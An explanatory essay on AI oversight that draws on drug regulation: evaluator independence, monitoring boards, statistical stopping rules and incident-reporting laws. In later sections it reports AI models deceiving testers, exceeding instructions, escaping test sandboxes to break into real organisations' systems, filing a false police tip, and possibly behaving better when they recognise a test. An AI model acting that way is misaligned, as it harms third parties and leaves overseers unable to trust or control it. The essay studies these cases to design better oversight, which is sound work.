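If she is right, publication rights matter more than in medicine or finance. A financial auditor can sign a short opinion because investors know which accounting rules it applied. An AI evaluator's opinion depends on judgement, and other researchers can't tell whether it was sound unless they see the evidence.

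### Drug companies pay too

The drug system allows evaluators to take money from the companies whose products they evaluate. Sponsors pay for most trials of new drugs, choose the hospitals and pay the investigators. Since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, they have also paid for much of the FDA's review. A company that submitted an application for a new drug with clinical data in fiscal year 2026 owed about $4.7 million, and user fees cover roughly two-thirds of what the agency spends on regulating human drugs.

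The fee a company pays the FDA to review its drug is less corrupting than one might expect, because the government sets the amount and the company owes it whether or not the FDA approves the drug. The company also can't choose its reviewers, or pay a different agency for US approval if it dislikes their decision.

User fees have still given the industry some influence. Congress has to renew them every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates with drug companies over what the money will buy, which is mainly a deadline for each review. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* that drugs approved just before their deadlines were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, the fees did harm by hurrying reviewers, even if no one favoured a particular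 company.

An AI developer that hires an evaluator has much more control. It chooses the evaluator, negotiates the fee and scope, and decides whether to hire the same people again. For example, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay its evaluator, Accenture, but has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding this work.

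In October, Anthropic said that an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company it evaluates, or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive losing any one client, but it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in customers believing that AI models are safe. METR has no such interest and takes no fee, but it would lose much of its most valuable work if developers stopped giving it access. Neither evaluator is fully independent, and a rule that dealt only with payment would not address METR's dependence on access.

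### Other ways to choose and pay

The most detailed plan for AI audits is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), by AVERI and many collaborators, including some from METR and Apollo Research. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how much confidence they deserve. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole company. At the fourth, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

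Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice, as of January 2026, at the first level. They want the leading companies to reach the second soon, which would mean more access to private information and less reliance on the company's statements. METR's team inside Anthropic seems to be moving toward that level. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level. A label like this would still be useful, because METR could then state in a few words what it now has to explain in footnotes.

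The plan also has rules to keep auditors independent. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and anyone moving between an audit firm and an AI company, in either direction, would have to wait before starting. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Companies could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence its conclusions, which would permit METR's courtesy draft and forbid OpenAI's approval clause. Another body, modelled on the one Congress created to oversee accounting firms after the Enron scandal, would audit the auditors.

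Governments have begun to require audits before settling most of these details. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires them from 2028. Under the voluntary White House Accord, the six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before anyone has written the standards the auditors might be expected to check.

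A duty to hire an auditor can achieve very little if the law is badly drafted. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but was apparently too narrow to change what employers did. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit. The law let employers decide whether their tools were covered, so an employer that posted nothing may not have broken it.

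Several proposals would put someone between the company and its auditor. The advocacy group Fathom favours licensed verification organisations, which also appear in two of the bills before Congress. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government would set the safety outcomes and the organisations would compete to check whether companies had met them. Companies that opted in would get a trusted label and more legal certainty. Licensing would keep out frauds, but if companies can pick their verifier, the verifiers have a reason to compete on leniency as well as quality. The government would need to check their work to prevent this.

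The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a federal clearinghouse, rather than AI companies, choose the auditors. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors, assign them to companies, and pay them from fees that companies opt into. A similar plan in Tech Policy Press would have an independent non-profit run a pooled fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The plan would require assessors to have good security and a record of testing AI systems, and would include a list of approved methods that could change with the technology.

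Good experimental evidence supports this kind of design, though it comes from factories. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in which some plants got randomly assigned auditors. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, and a second team checked some of their readings. Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was above. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants responded by polluting less.

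The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the assignment, the pay or the checks. The checks would be the hardest to copy. A second team can measure the smoke from the same chimney and get a number everyone accepts, but two AI evaluators who read the same transcripts may honestly disagree. A clearinghouse would therefore have trouble telling a lenient auditor from one with a different opinion. This could be easier for narrow questions, such as whether a company ran the tests it had promised.

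The clearinghouse would also be vulnerable to political pressure because it would be federal. The White House could use that pressure to influence which auditors were accredited and where they were sent. The Federation of American Scientists prefers accredited private auditors to government testers partly because, it argues, recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, but that concern applies to the clearinghouse too. There are already concerns about the independence of the government's own AI testing centre.

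The optional fees are a more basic weakness. A drug company can't opt out of the FDA's review and still sell its drug. An AI company that disliked its assigned auditor could leave the clearinghouse and hire someone friendlier, unless a law or its customers gave it a reason to stay. Insurers and government buyers could do this by refusing to deal with companies that had left. Even then, the auditor would need a right to see the company's records and publish its own conclusions. Otherwise, it would have to negotiate for both with the company it was auditing.

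## Independent boards that watch the data and can call a halt

An auditor who arrives when a model is finished can only comment on choices the developer has already made. In large drug trials, a small group of outsiders reads the results while the trial is still running and can advise the sponsor to stop it.

### How a monitoring board works

The FDA calls a trial's data monitoring board a data monitoring committee. According to *Interim Monitoring*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides on trial statistics, the board has three to nine members, mostly doctors, with one or two statisticians and an ethicist, and typically meets once or twice a year. The sponsor usually appoints and pays the members. Apart from the statistician who prepares their figures, they are normally the only people who know how patients on the drug are doing compared with patients on placebo.

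If a sponsor learned halfway through a trial that its drug was doing poorly, it could switch to an endpoint that made the drug look better. Some doctors would stop enrolling patients if they learned that the drug was working, because half of those patients would get a placebo.

The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) recommends that each board agree a written charter before it sees any comparison between the groups, and ideally before the first patient enrols. The charter lists the questions the board has to answer, when it will meet, which data it will get and what it may recommend. Apart from their fee, members should have no ongoing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors. The chair of rofecoxib's safety board, who held Merck shares, would have failed this test. The FDA also advises against appointing people with well-known strong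 views on the drug.

Many boards split their meetings into an open session and a closed one. In the open session, the sponsor's staff can join a discussion of how fast the trial is recruiting or how many patients have dropped out. They then leave, and the board looks at the unblinded results, which compare the groups. Afterwards it recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial. A change could be a lower dose, a warning to the patients or the exclusion of people who seem especially at risk. The board usually recommends continuing. It can say so in one sentence, because the sponsor might learn from any detail which group was ahead.

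The sponsor can formally refuse the board's recommendation, though sponsors almost always accept, according to the University of Washington slides. A sponsor that ignored a safety warning would have to explain to the FDA and the hospitals' ethics committees why the trial was still running. The FDA asks sponsors to report every safety recommendation, and it could impose a clinical hold.

The idea of an independent monitoring board dates from 1967, when an outside advisory group wrote the Greenberg report for what was then the National Heart Institute. Protecting patients required someone to watch the results as they accumulated, and the people running the trial could not be expected to judge those results objectively. Government-funded trials adopted boards first, and boards became common in drug companies' trials in the 1990s.

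FDA regulations require a board only for certain emergency research on patients who haven't given consent. The agency strongly recommends one whenever patients in a trial risk death or serious harm. Its 2024 guidance is still a draft, so its 2006 guidance remains current.

### Why a board can't stop as soon as the drug looks good

Each time the board looks at the data, a useless drug has another chance to seem to work. Statisticians divide the difference between two groups by its standard error (roughly, how far luck alone would typically move it) to get a z-score. With one look at the end of the trial, a useless drug has a 5% chance of a z-score above 1.96 or below -1.96. If the board looks five times at equal intervals and stops the first time the score passes either threshold, the chance is 14.2%. With 20 looks it is 24.8%, which is less than the 64% for 20 independent outcomes because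 each look includes all the patients from the one before.

A board can solve this by demanding more at each look. In 1979 Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a method that demands a great deal early on and very little extra at the end. For five equally spaced looks, the boundary at look *k* is

z = 2.04 × √(5/k)

which keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5%. In the imaginary blood-pressure trial, with 90 patients in each group, the board would look after every 18:

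| Look | Patients in each group | z-score needed to stop | Benefit the drug would have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 4.56 | 18.2 points |
| 2 | 36 | 3.23 | 9.1 points |
| 3 | 54 | 2.63 | 6.1 points |
| 4 | 72 | 2.28 | 4.6 points |
| 5 | 90 | 2.04 | 3.6 points |

A drug with a true benefit of 5 points would more often than not cross the boundary by the fourth look, so the trial could finish early. The extra looks require few additional patients. In an example from the slides, a trial with a single look needs 165 patients in each group, and one with four O'Brien–Fleming looks needs 168. An older method that uses the same boundary at every look needs 195. But if a trial stops because its results look unusually good, those results are probably partly due to chance, so the benefit it reports tends to be too high.

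Boards usually accept weaker evidence of harm than of benefit. A sponsor has to prove that its drug works before doctors prescribe it to thousands of people, but a board can stop a trial with less proof that the drug is killing volunteers. A false alarm can still deprive patients of a useful drug. If the drug also seems to be helping, the FDA suggests that the board may need a more precise measure of the harm to weigh against the benefit.

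### The heart drugs that raised the death rate

In the 1980s, doctors often gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress extra heartbeats. Patients with many extra beats were about four times as likely to die, and two approved drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the beats very well. No trial had shown that patients who took the drugs lived longer. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute started the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial in 1987 to find out whether they did. Some doctors thought it was unethical to give anyone a placebo.

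The investigators were so confident that they planned to test only for benefit. The board first met before any patient had enrolled, as DeMets and Friedman recount in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. It asked for stronger evidence of benefit than the investigators had planned to require, and added a boundary for harm, which it called advisory because it wanted to be free to use its judgement.

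In September 1988, the board saw its first results. To stay objective, members had chosen to see the groups labeled only as X and Y. One group had 3 sudden deaths and the other had 19. The members decided these were too few to act on, whichever group was taking the drugs, and didn't ask which it was. According to the University of Washington slides, this blinding was a mistake, because members who don't know the answer fall back on what they already believe. But the count was also incomplete. Late reports from the hospitals would have made it 10 against 22, which wouldn't have crossed the harm boundary.

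The gap kept widening. The centre that collected the data alerted the institute in January, and in early March the board learned on a conference call that the extra deaths were among patients taking the drugs. It asked for checks on the treatment codes and for a search for unreported deaths. The results held up, and in April 1989 the board recommended dropping encainide and flecainide. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gave these figures:

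| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |

The institute heard the same day and stopped that part of the trial, which had recorded only about 15% of the expected events. Manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking the two drugs (Maloney, 1989, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*). If even a quarter of them faced the same extra risk as the trial's patients, the drugs would have killed about 2,300 people in ten months. Many doctors were angry that they learned the news from the press. Officials thought telling doctors first would have taken several months.

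The April results show why a lower standard for harm matters. The z-score for harm across all the drugs in the trial was 3.22, just past the board's boundary of 2.97. An O'Brien–Fleming boundary would have been about 5 at that stage, so a board using it would have let the trial go on. Stopping in September 1988 would have spared some patients, but 22 deaths might not have changed the minds of doctors, who believed in these drugs.

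The trial is one of nine cases of harmful treatments in a casebook on monitoring. DeMets, Furberg and Friedman report in *Introduction to Case Studies Showing Harmful Effects of the Intervention* that eight of the nine ended early. They chose the cases for teaching, so this isn't a success rate for boards in general.

### A board corrects a press release

On Monday 22 March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine was 79% effective in its American trial. BioSpace's *U.S. Officials* reports that the figure came from an interim analysis of 141 cases among 32,449 participants. Late that day, the trial's board told the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases that the company might have used outdated information (CIDRAP, *Officials reexamining AstraZeneca COVID vaccine data*). The institute made the complaint public early on Tuesday, warning of "an incomplete view of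 the efficacy data" (Gale, 2021).

The New York Times then obtained the board's letter to the company. The vaccine's efficacy was closer to 69–74% on the data available to the board, according to ContagionLive's *NIAID, Review Board Challenges New AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Data* (2021). AstraZeneca agreed to provide newer figures and later that week announced an efficacy of 76%.

A three-point difference would hardly affect anyone's decision to get vaccinated, and the new figure was above the board's range. In summarizing the letter, ContagionLive wrote that the company had deliberately misled the public, which goes further than the institute's cautious statement. But AstraZeneca's number was challenged within a day, whereas readers of the rofecoxib article waited five years to learn about the three missing heart attacks. The board could object because it had seen newer data than the company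 had announced, and the company could hardly ignore the objection because the board had also gone to a government institute.

### What AI companies have instead

A monitoring board's members have no stake in the result, see the data as it comes in, follow a mandate set in advance and have a way to get the trial stopped. AI companies have bodies with some of these properties.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the most independent on paper. Fortune reported in October 2026 that its trustees elect a majority of the company's directors and are not allowed to hold company stock directly. The Trust can also request an external review of Anthropic's risk reports. Mowshowitz pointed out that it hadn't done so for the August 2026 report, and thought it should at least do so for the next one. METR's October review covered parts of the August report anyway, but Anthropic could have vetoed it.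 A review requested by the Trust might have been harder to veto.

Even if the Trust used this power every time, it would get only an opinion on a finished document. The August report covered events only up to 15 July. A monitoring board that saw only the sponsor's published reports could do little to protect the trial's patients. The Trust has more influence through the directors it elects, who can overrule the company's managers, but stopping a training run by replacing directors would be slow.

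OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is stronger in its power to halt a release. OpenAI made it an independent committee of the board in September 2024, chaired by the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter. The company said at the time that its leaders would brief the committee on safety tests of major models. The committee could, with the full board, delay a release. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's authority to halt releases a condition of allowing OpenAI to restructure.

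On paper the committee has more power than a drug trial's board, which can only recommend. But its members are directors of the organisation, so they are responsible for its success as well as its safety. They also depend on briefings from the executives whose release they might delay, whereas a drug trial's board gets the results directly from an independent statistician.

| | Stake in the result | Sees results as they come in | Mandate | Route to a halt |
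|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trial's monitoring board | None beyond a fee | Yes, unblinded | Written charter | Recommends; sponsors almost always accept |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees may not directly hold stock | Its review power covers finished reports | Broad | Indirect, through the directors it elects |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Members are directors | Company leaders brief it | Broad | Can halt a release |
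| METR's team inside Anthropic | No fee, but needs continued access | To a large extent | Agreed with the company | None |

### OpenAI stops its own model

OpenAI's best-known halt was its own decision. On 28 September 2026, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained that the model was highly deceptive and willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It was also supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). People would therefore have checked its work less often, which would have made the misbehaviour more dangerous.

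OpenAI deserves credit for this decision, which shows that a developer's own tests can stop a product it was about to sell. It is weaker evidence about what OpenAI would do next time. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so it could risk disappointing customers in October. A company with nothing else to sell and a competitor about to launch might have found that the same model met the bar. Outsiders can't tell from Jain's explanation how far short the model fell, or how close to the bar earlier models were when OpenAI released them.

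An independent board would have added little in September, when the company stopped on its own. It would matter more if some staff thought a model fell short and managers wanted to release it anyway. It could also ask what happens to a model after the company shelves it. Jain said OpenAI wanted development to be safe inside the company as well as after release, but cancelling a launch doesn't by itself stop employees from using the model.

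### A charter for a training run

A developer could set up a monitoring board without waiting for Congress. The FDA's advice on charters is a reasonable starting point.

The board might have five members, with experience in AI evaluation, computer security, statistics, the relevant sciences and drug trial monitoring. Members would get a fixed fee for the whole training run and own no shares in the developer or its competitors. Most people with the right expertise will have worked with at least one developer. The FDA has the same problem with drug researchers, and warns that too strict a definition of independence can exclude the people who know most. A reasonable compromise would be to bar current financial ties and have members disclose past ones.

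The board's mandate should be a set of questions it can answer. Has the model reached a threshold in the company's safety policy? Does it deceive people or exceed its instructions more often than the previous model did? Would anyone notice if it misbehaved inside the company? METR recommends asking similar questions about developers' internal use of AI, including whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. The board would follow one model from checkpoint to checkpoint, while METR's periodic outside reports cover several models and companies at once.

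| When the board looks | What it would advise on |
|---|---|
| When the initial training ends | Which dangers to test for during the rest of training |
| At fixed checkpoints after that | Whether training should continue as planned |
| Before the model first acts on real systems | What it may do, and who watches it |
| Before each large expansion of internal use | Whether the monitoring is good enough |
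| Before release | Whether the results support the developer's safety case |
| Within two days of a serious incident | Whether to pause use of the model |

A developer can't stay blind to the results as a drug sponsor does, because its engineers need test scores to train the model. But it could keep some tests from them. A separate team would run these tests at each interim review and send the scores only to the board, which would discuss them in a closed session. This would also make it harder for the engineers to train the model, deliberately or not, to pass those tests. If a score revealed a danger, the board would tell the developer what it needed to know to fix the problem.

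As with the drug trial rule on harm, one bad result should be enough for the board to recommend a pause while testers repeat the test. A pause is easier to undo in AI than in medicine, since the developer can save the checkpoint and carry on later. But if the run used 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, leaving them idle would waste $4.8 million a day. The developer could reduce the loss by using the chips for other work, or by letting training continue and pausing only the model's access to real systems.

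The developer could decline a recommendation from the board, but it would have to send written reasons to its directors and a government AI institute, and disclose the refusal in the system card. Otherwise, a company could ignore its board in secret. Brundage and colleagues want auditors' unredacted reports to go to directors, and sometimes to regulators. They also propose that an audit's findings expire automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. The board's permission to continue should also expire if the developer gives the model new tools or much more freedom.

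A board that met twice a year would be too slow to oversee models released at the pace OpenAI was setting in September. The FDA doubts that an ordinary board is practical even for short drug trials. If a board is still important for safety, the agency suggests planned pauses before each higher dose, or an independent monitor who can act faster. An AI developer could do both, by pausing each time before it gives the model more freedom and by keeping one board member on call.

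### No placebo group and no agreed boundary

An AI board would lack a comparison group like the one that revealed the danger of the heart trial's third drug, moricizine. Before the main trial, every patient briefly took one or more of the drugs so that doctors could find one that suppressed the extra beats. The death rate in this run-in period seemed high, but without a placebo group nobody could tell whether the drugs or the patients' bad hearts were responsible. After dropping encainide and flecainide, the board recommended continuing with moricizine, which had looked slightly beneficial. This time the investigators gave some patients a placebo during a two-week run-in. By July 1991 there had been 15 sudden deaths on moricizine and 3 on placebo, and the trial ended.

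A training run is like the first version of that run-in, since every checkpoint has had the treatment. If a model deceives its testers in 6% of tasks, the board needs a comparison, and the obvious one is the previous model. The FDA accepts that a board can be useful in a trial that relies on historical data instead of a control group. But testers change their tests between models, and a fall from 6% to 3% might only mean that the newer model is better at recognising a test.

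To test the effect of a single stage of training, developers can make two copies of a checkpoint, put only one through the new stage and then give both the same tests. This is a better comparison than a drug trial can make, because researchers can't copy a patient. Doing this for a whole frontier model would roughly double the cost of training, so it would mostly be useful for short stages or small models.

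The O'Brien–Fleming boundary doesn't carry over either, because it assumes that the drug stays the same while evidence builds up. Each checkpoint is a different model, so the board can't simply add its results to those of the last one. If fresh tests on 20 checkpoints each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the board would again face a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, as with 20 independent outcomes.

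Suppose the board recommended stopping only if the model also failed a second, fresh test. The chance of two false alarms in a row would be 0.25% at each checkpoint, or about 5% over all 20. But if each test caught a dangerous model 80% of the time, both would catch it only 64% of the time. A better rule would be to pause at the first alarm, run a much larger second test, and resume only if its results were reassuring.

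The hardest part is deciding how bad a result has to be to justify a halt. The heart trial's board could count deaths, but an AI board would have to count deceptions, which are harder to agree on, and nobody has established what rate should stop a training run. The developer could propose a threshold for each test before training starts, and the board could reject any that looked too lenient. These thresholds should be advisory, like the one in the heart trial, because some will turn out to be wrong.

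The heart trial also gives a reason not to rely on test scores alone. Encainide and flecainide improved the measurement doctors were watching, but more of the patients who took them died. A model's honesty scores could likewise improve while its behavior in real work got worse, so the board should see records of what the model has done inside the company as well as its test results.

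## Reporting harm during testing and after release

A monitoring board reviews a trial's combined results a few times a year. Between meetings, somebody has to notice that one patient's skin has turned yellow, record it and tell the sponsor. Drug law specifies who must do this and how fast, with separate rules for trials and for drugs on sale.

### Two channels for bad news

During a trial, the doctor records adverse events and must tell the sponsor immediately about any serious one. An adverse event counts even if the drug didn't cause it, so a patient who breaks her leg skiing has had one. Under FDA regulations, an event is serious if it causes death, endangers life, or leads to a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect, or if it would have done so without treatment.

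The sponsor then has to judge whether there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused the event, and whether the event was unexpected, meaning that the briefing document for investigators doesn't list it. If both are true, the sponsor must report the event within 15 days, or within 7 if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening. The report goes to the FDA and to every investigator testing the drug, because another hospital may be about to give someone the same dose.

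Once the drug is on sale, the manufacturer has 15 days to tell the FDA about any serious and unexpected event it learns of, even if it doubts that the drug was responsible. Less urgent cases go into periodic summaries. Doctors and patients can also report to the FDA directly, but no law requires them to. The reports go into a database, long known as the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System, which anyone can search.

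### What a clean record can prove

Suppose 3,000 people take the imaginary blood-pressure drug and none of them suffers liver damage. The true rate could still be above zero. To find the highest rate that is reasonably consistent with this result, statisticians look for the rate *p* at which a run of *n* patients without a single case would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

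If a side effect doesn't occur in any of the patients in a trial, the rule of three estimates how common it could still be. The upper limit, with 95% confidence, is three divided by the number of patients. For 3,000 patients with no cases of liver damage, the limit is 1 in 1,000. If two million people then take the drug, as many as 2,000 could suffer liver damage that never appeared in the trials. Only reports from ordinary use are likely to reveal it.

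Those reports are bad at revealing when a drug makes a common illness more common. Heart attacks are common in people with high blood pressure, so a doctor whose patient has one will seldom suspect the pills. A drug that raised the rate by half could kill thousands of people without producing an unusual-looking report. A trial with a control group can detect the increase by comparing the number of heart attacks in each group, as a placebo-controlled trial eventually did for rofecoxib.

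By the same arithmetic, an AI model that passes 1,000 safety tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 3 in 1,000. If people use it a million times a day, it could fail 3,000 times a day. Lowering that limit to one failure a day would take three million tests without a failure. Unlike a drug company, an AI developer could run that many, but something has to check every transcript, and the checker makes mistakes too.

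Even that depends on the tests being a random sample of real use. They aren't, because users ask for things no tester thought of, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

The rule also helps in judging a company's search of its own records. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on conversations with its outside contractors. When Anthropic discovered this, it had Claude search the transcripts. According to The Next Web, Claude flagged 1,197 as high risk, most of them from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the model's limits. Staff read all 62 that had neither explanation, plus 30 of the deliberate tests chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Finding none in a sample of 30 doesn't rule out a rate of about 10%, which would be more than 30 of the roughly 380 transcripts in that group.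 Anthropic has other good reasons to think the real number is much lower.

### Finding a pattern in the reports

The FDA's database receives far too many reports for anyone to investigate each one. Analysts therefore look for drugs with an unusually large share of one kind of report. The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio. Suppose the database contains these reports:

| | Liver injury | Everything else | Total |
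|---|---|---|---|
| The blood-pressure drug | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 5,000 | 495,000 | 500,000 |

Liver injury makes up 3% of the reports on this drug and 1% of the reports on the others:

PRR = (30 / 1,000) ÷ (5,000 / 500,000) = 3

Under a common rule of thumb, a ratio is a signal if it is at least 2, is based on at least three cases, and is too large to attribute to chance. Someone should then read the 30 reports and look for other explanations, such as heavy drinking or a second drug.

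The database doesn't count the people who took the drug without trouble, so 30 cases could have come from 10,000 patients or from 10 million. A ratio of 3 therefore doesn't mean that the drug triples the risk of liver injury. The ratio can also fall for reasons unrelated to liver injury. If a news story about dizziness prompted 2,000 patients to report it, liver injury's share would drop to 30 of 3,000 reports, or 1%, and the signal would vanish even though the number of liver injuries hadn't changed.

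### How the drug system has missed harm

In 1993 doctors at the National Institutes of Health were testing a drug called fialuridine on 15 people with hepatitis B. About three months into the trial, one patient's liver failed. The doctors stopped the drug for everyone, but the damage kept developing after the last dose. Seven patients in all suffered liver failure. Five died, and two survived with transplants.

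Patients in earlier, shorter trials had also fallen ill, and some had died. The doctors had a plausible explanation for each case, because hepatitis B itself damages the liver, and an effective treatment can briefly worsen liver test results while the immune system clears infected cells. The FDA later reviewed the cases together and concluded that the drug had probably caused several of them. A panel from the Institute of Medicine subsequently defended the researchers for the most part, since the drug's toxic effects appeared slowly and resembled the disease. Both views may be right, because competent people can explain away cases when they consider them one by one. Somebody therefore also has to review the cases as a group.

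In January 2016, in Rennes, France, a contract research company called Biotrial was giving healthy volunteers rising doses of an experimental drug for the Portuguese manufacturer Bial. On the evening of 10 January, one of the men on the highest repeated dose went to hospital. The next morning, staff gave the other five men in his group their next dose without first finding out how he was. The man in hospital died a week later, and four of the other five developed neurological symptoms. French government inspectors criticised Biotrial for continuing to give the drug, for not telling the other men what had happened, and for taking three days after it stopped the trial to inform the regulator. That delay would still have easily met the American deadline. A reporting deadline doesn't protect volunteers who are due another dose the next morning, so a trial also needs a rule about when to stop.

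After approval, the usual problem is underreporting. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies that compared the number of reactions doctors reported with the number that had occurred. In the median study, 94% went unreported. At that rate, the 30 reports of liver injury would represent 500 cases. But the middle half of the studies' estimates ranged from 82% to 98%, which would put the number of cases anywhere from about 170 to 1,500.

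Sponsors running trials used to send the FDA individual reports of almost anything serious, including heart attacks among elderly heart patients, because over-reporting carried no penalty. A reviewer can learn almost nothing from one such report. In 2010 the FDA narrowed the rule, so that a sponsor should report a single case only if the event is often caused by drugs and otherwise rare, such as severe liver injury. For events that are common even without the drug, the sponsor should compare the trial groups and report the events if they are more frequent in the group taking the drug.

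Many sponsors continued as before. FDA staff checked 160 urgent reports from cancer trials and found only 22 informative, as Jarow and colleagues reported in 2016. Any reporting law for AI has to prevent companies both from withholding what matters and from burying it among uninformative reports.

### The AI reporting laws

No American federal law requires AI developers to report incidents. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws passed in California, New York and Illinois that do, but only California's was in force in early December 2026. The EU's reporting duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

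| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Yes, though signing the Code is voluntary | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Who reports | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| To whom | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new state technology office |
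| What | Death; serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Death or injury from stolen parameters or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Death or injury from stolen parameters or loss of control; catastrophic harm |
| How fast | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
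| Can the public read the reports? | Generally not | No, but the state will publish anonymised summaries from 2027 | Exempt from the public records law |

The Code's reporting deadlines depend on the harm. Developers must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and most other harms within 15. One reason to allow longer for a death than for a breach is that it can take time to work out whether a model contributed to the death.

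New York's AI safety law sets a high threshold for catastrophe. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that the law is concerned with a model that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general has set up a team to enforce the law.

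The biggest difference from the FDA's database is that the AI incident reports are confidential. Some secrecy makes sense, because a report may describe a weakness that attackers could use before anyone fixes it. But the FDA removes patients' names and publishes the rest, and a state could protect the identities of AI incident victims in the same way. Each state keeps its own confidential file, so officials in one state may not know what another has received. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange the reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

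### The 2026 incidents against the rules

The best-documented AI incidents of 2026 happened during testing. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises built by an outside partner, Irregular. The exercises were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but a misconfiguration left them connected. One of the break-ins exposed several hundred rows of a company's live data. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case while preparing transcripts for METR, and widened its search.

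Also in August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed two incidents that outside evaluators had found. Irregular's misconfigured exercises had also let OpenAI models onto the internet, where one broke into a real website with the same name as the exercise's fictional target. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately left internet access on so that models could fetch tools as a real attacker would. It identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test, two of which involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

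Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model submitted a false tip for the Philadelphia police through a form about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the website's records marked the tip as spam and nobody forwarded it to the police, who first heard of it from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days after it was submitted.

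Few, if any, of these incidents seem to meet the definitions in the state laws. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. California's law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight in its four break-ins. New York's faster, 72-hour deadline would have made no difference, because it applies only to the events listed in the law.

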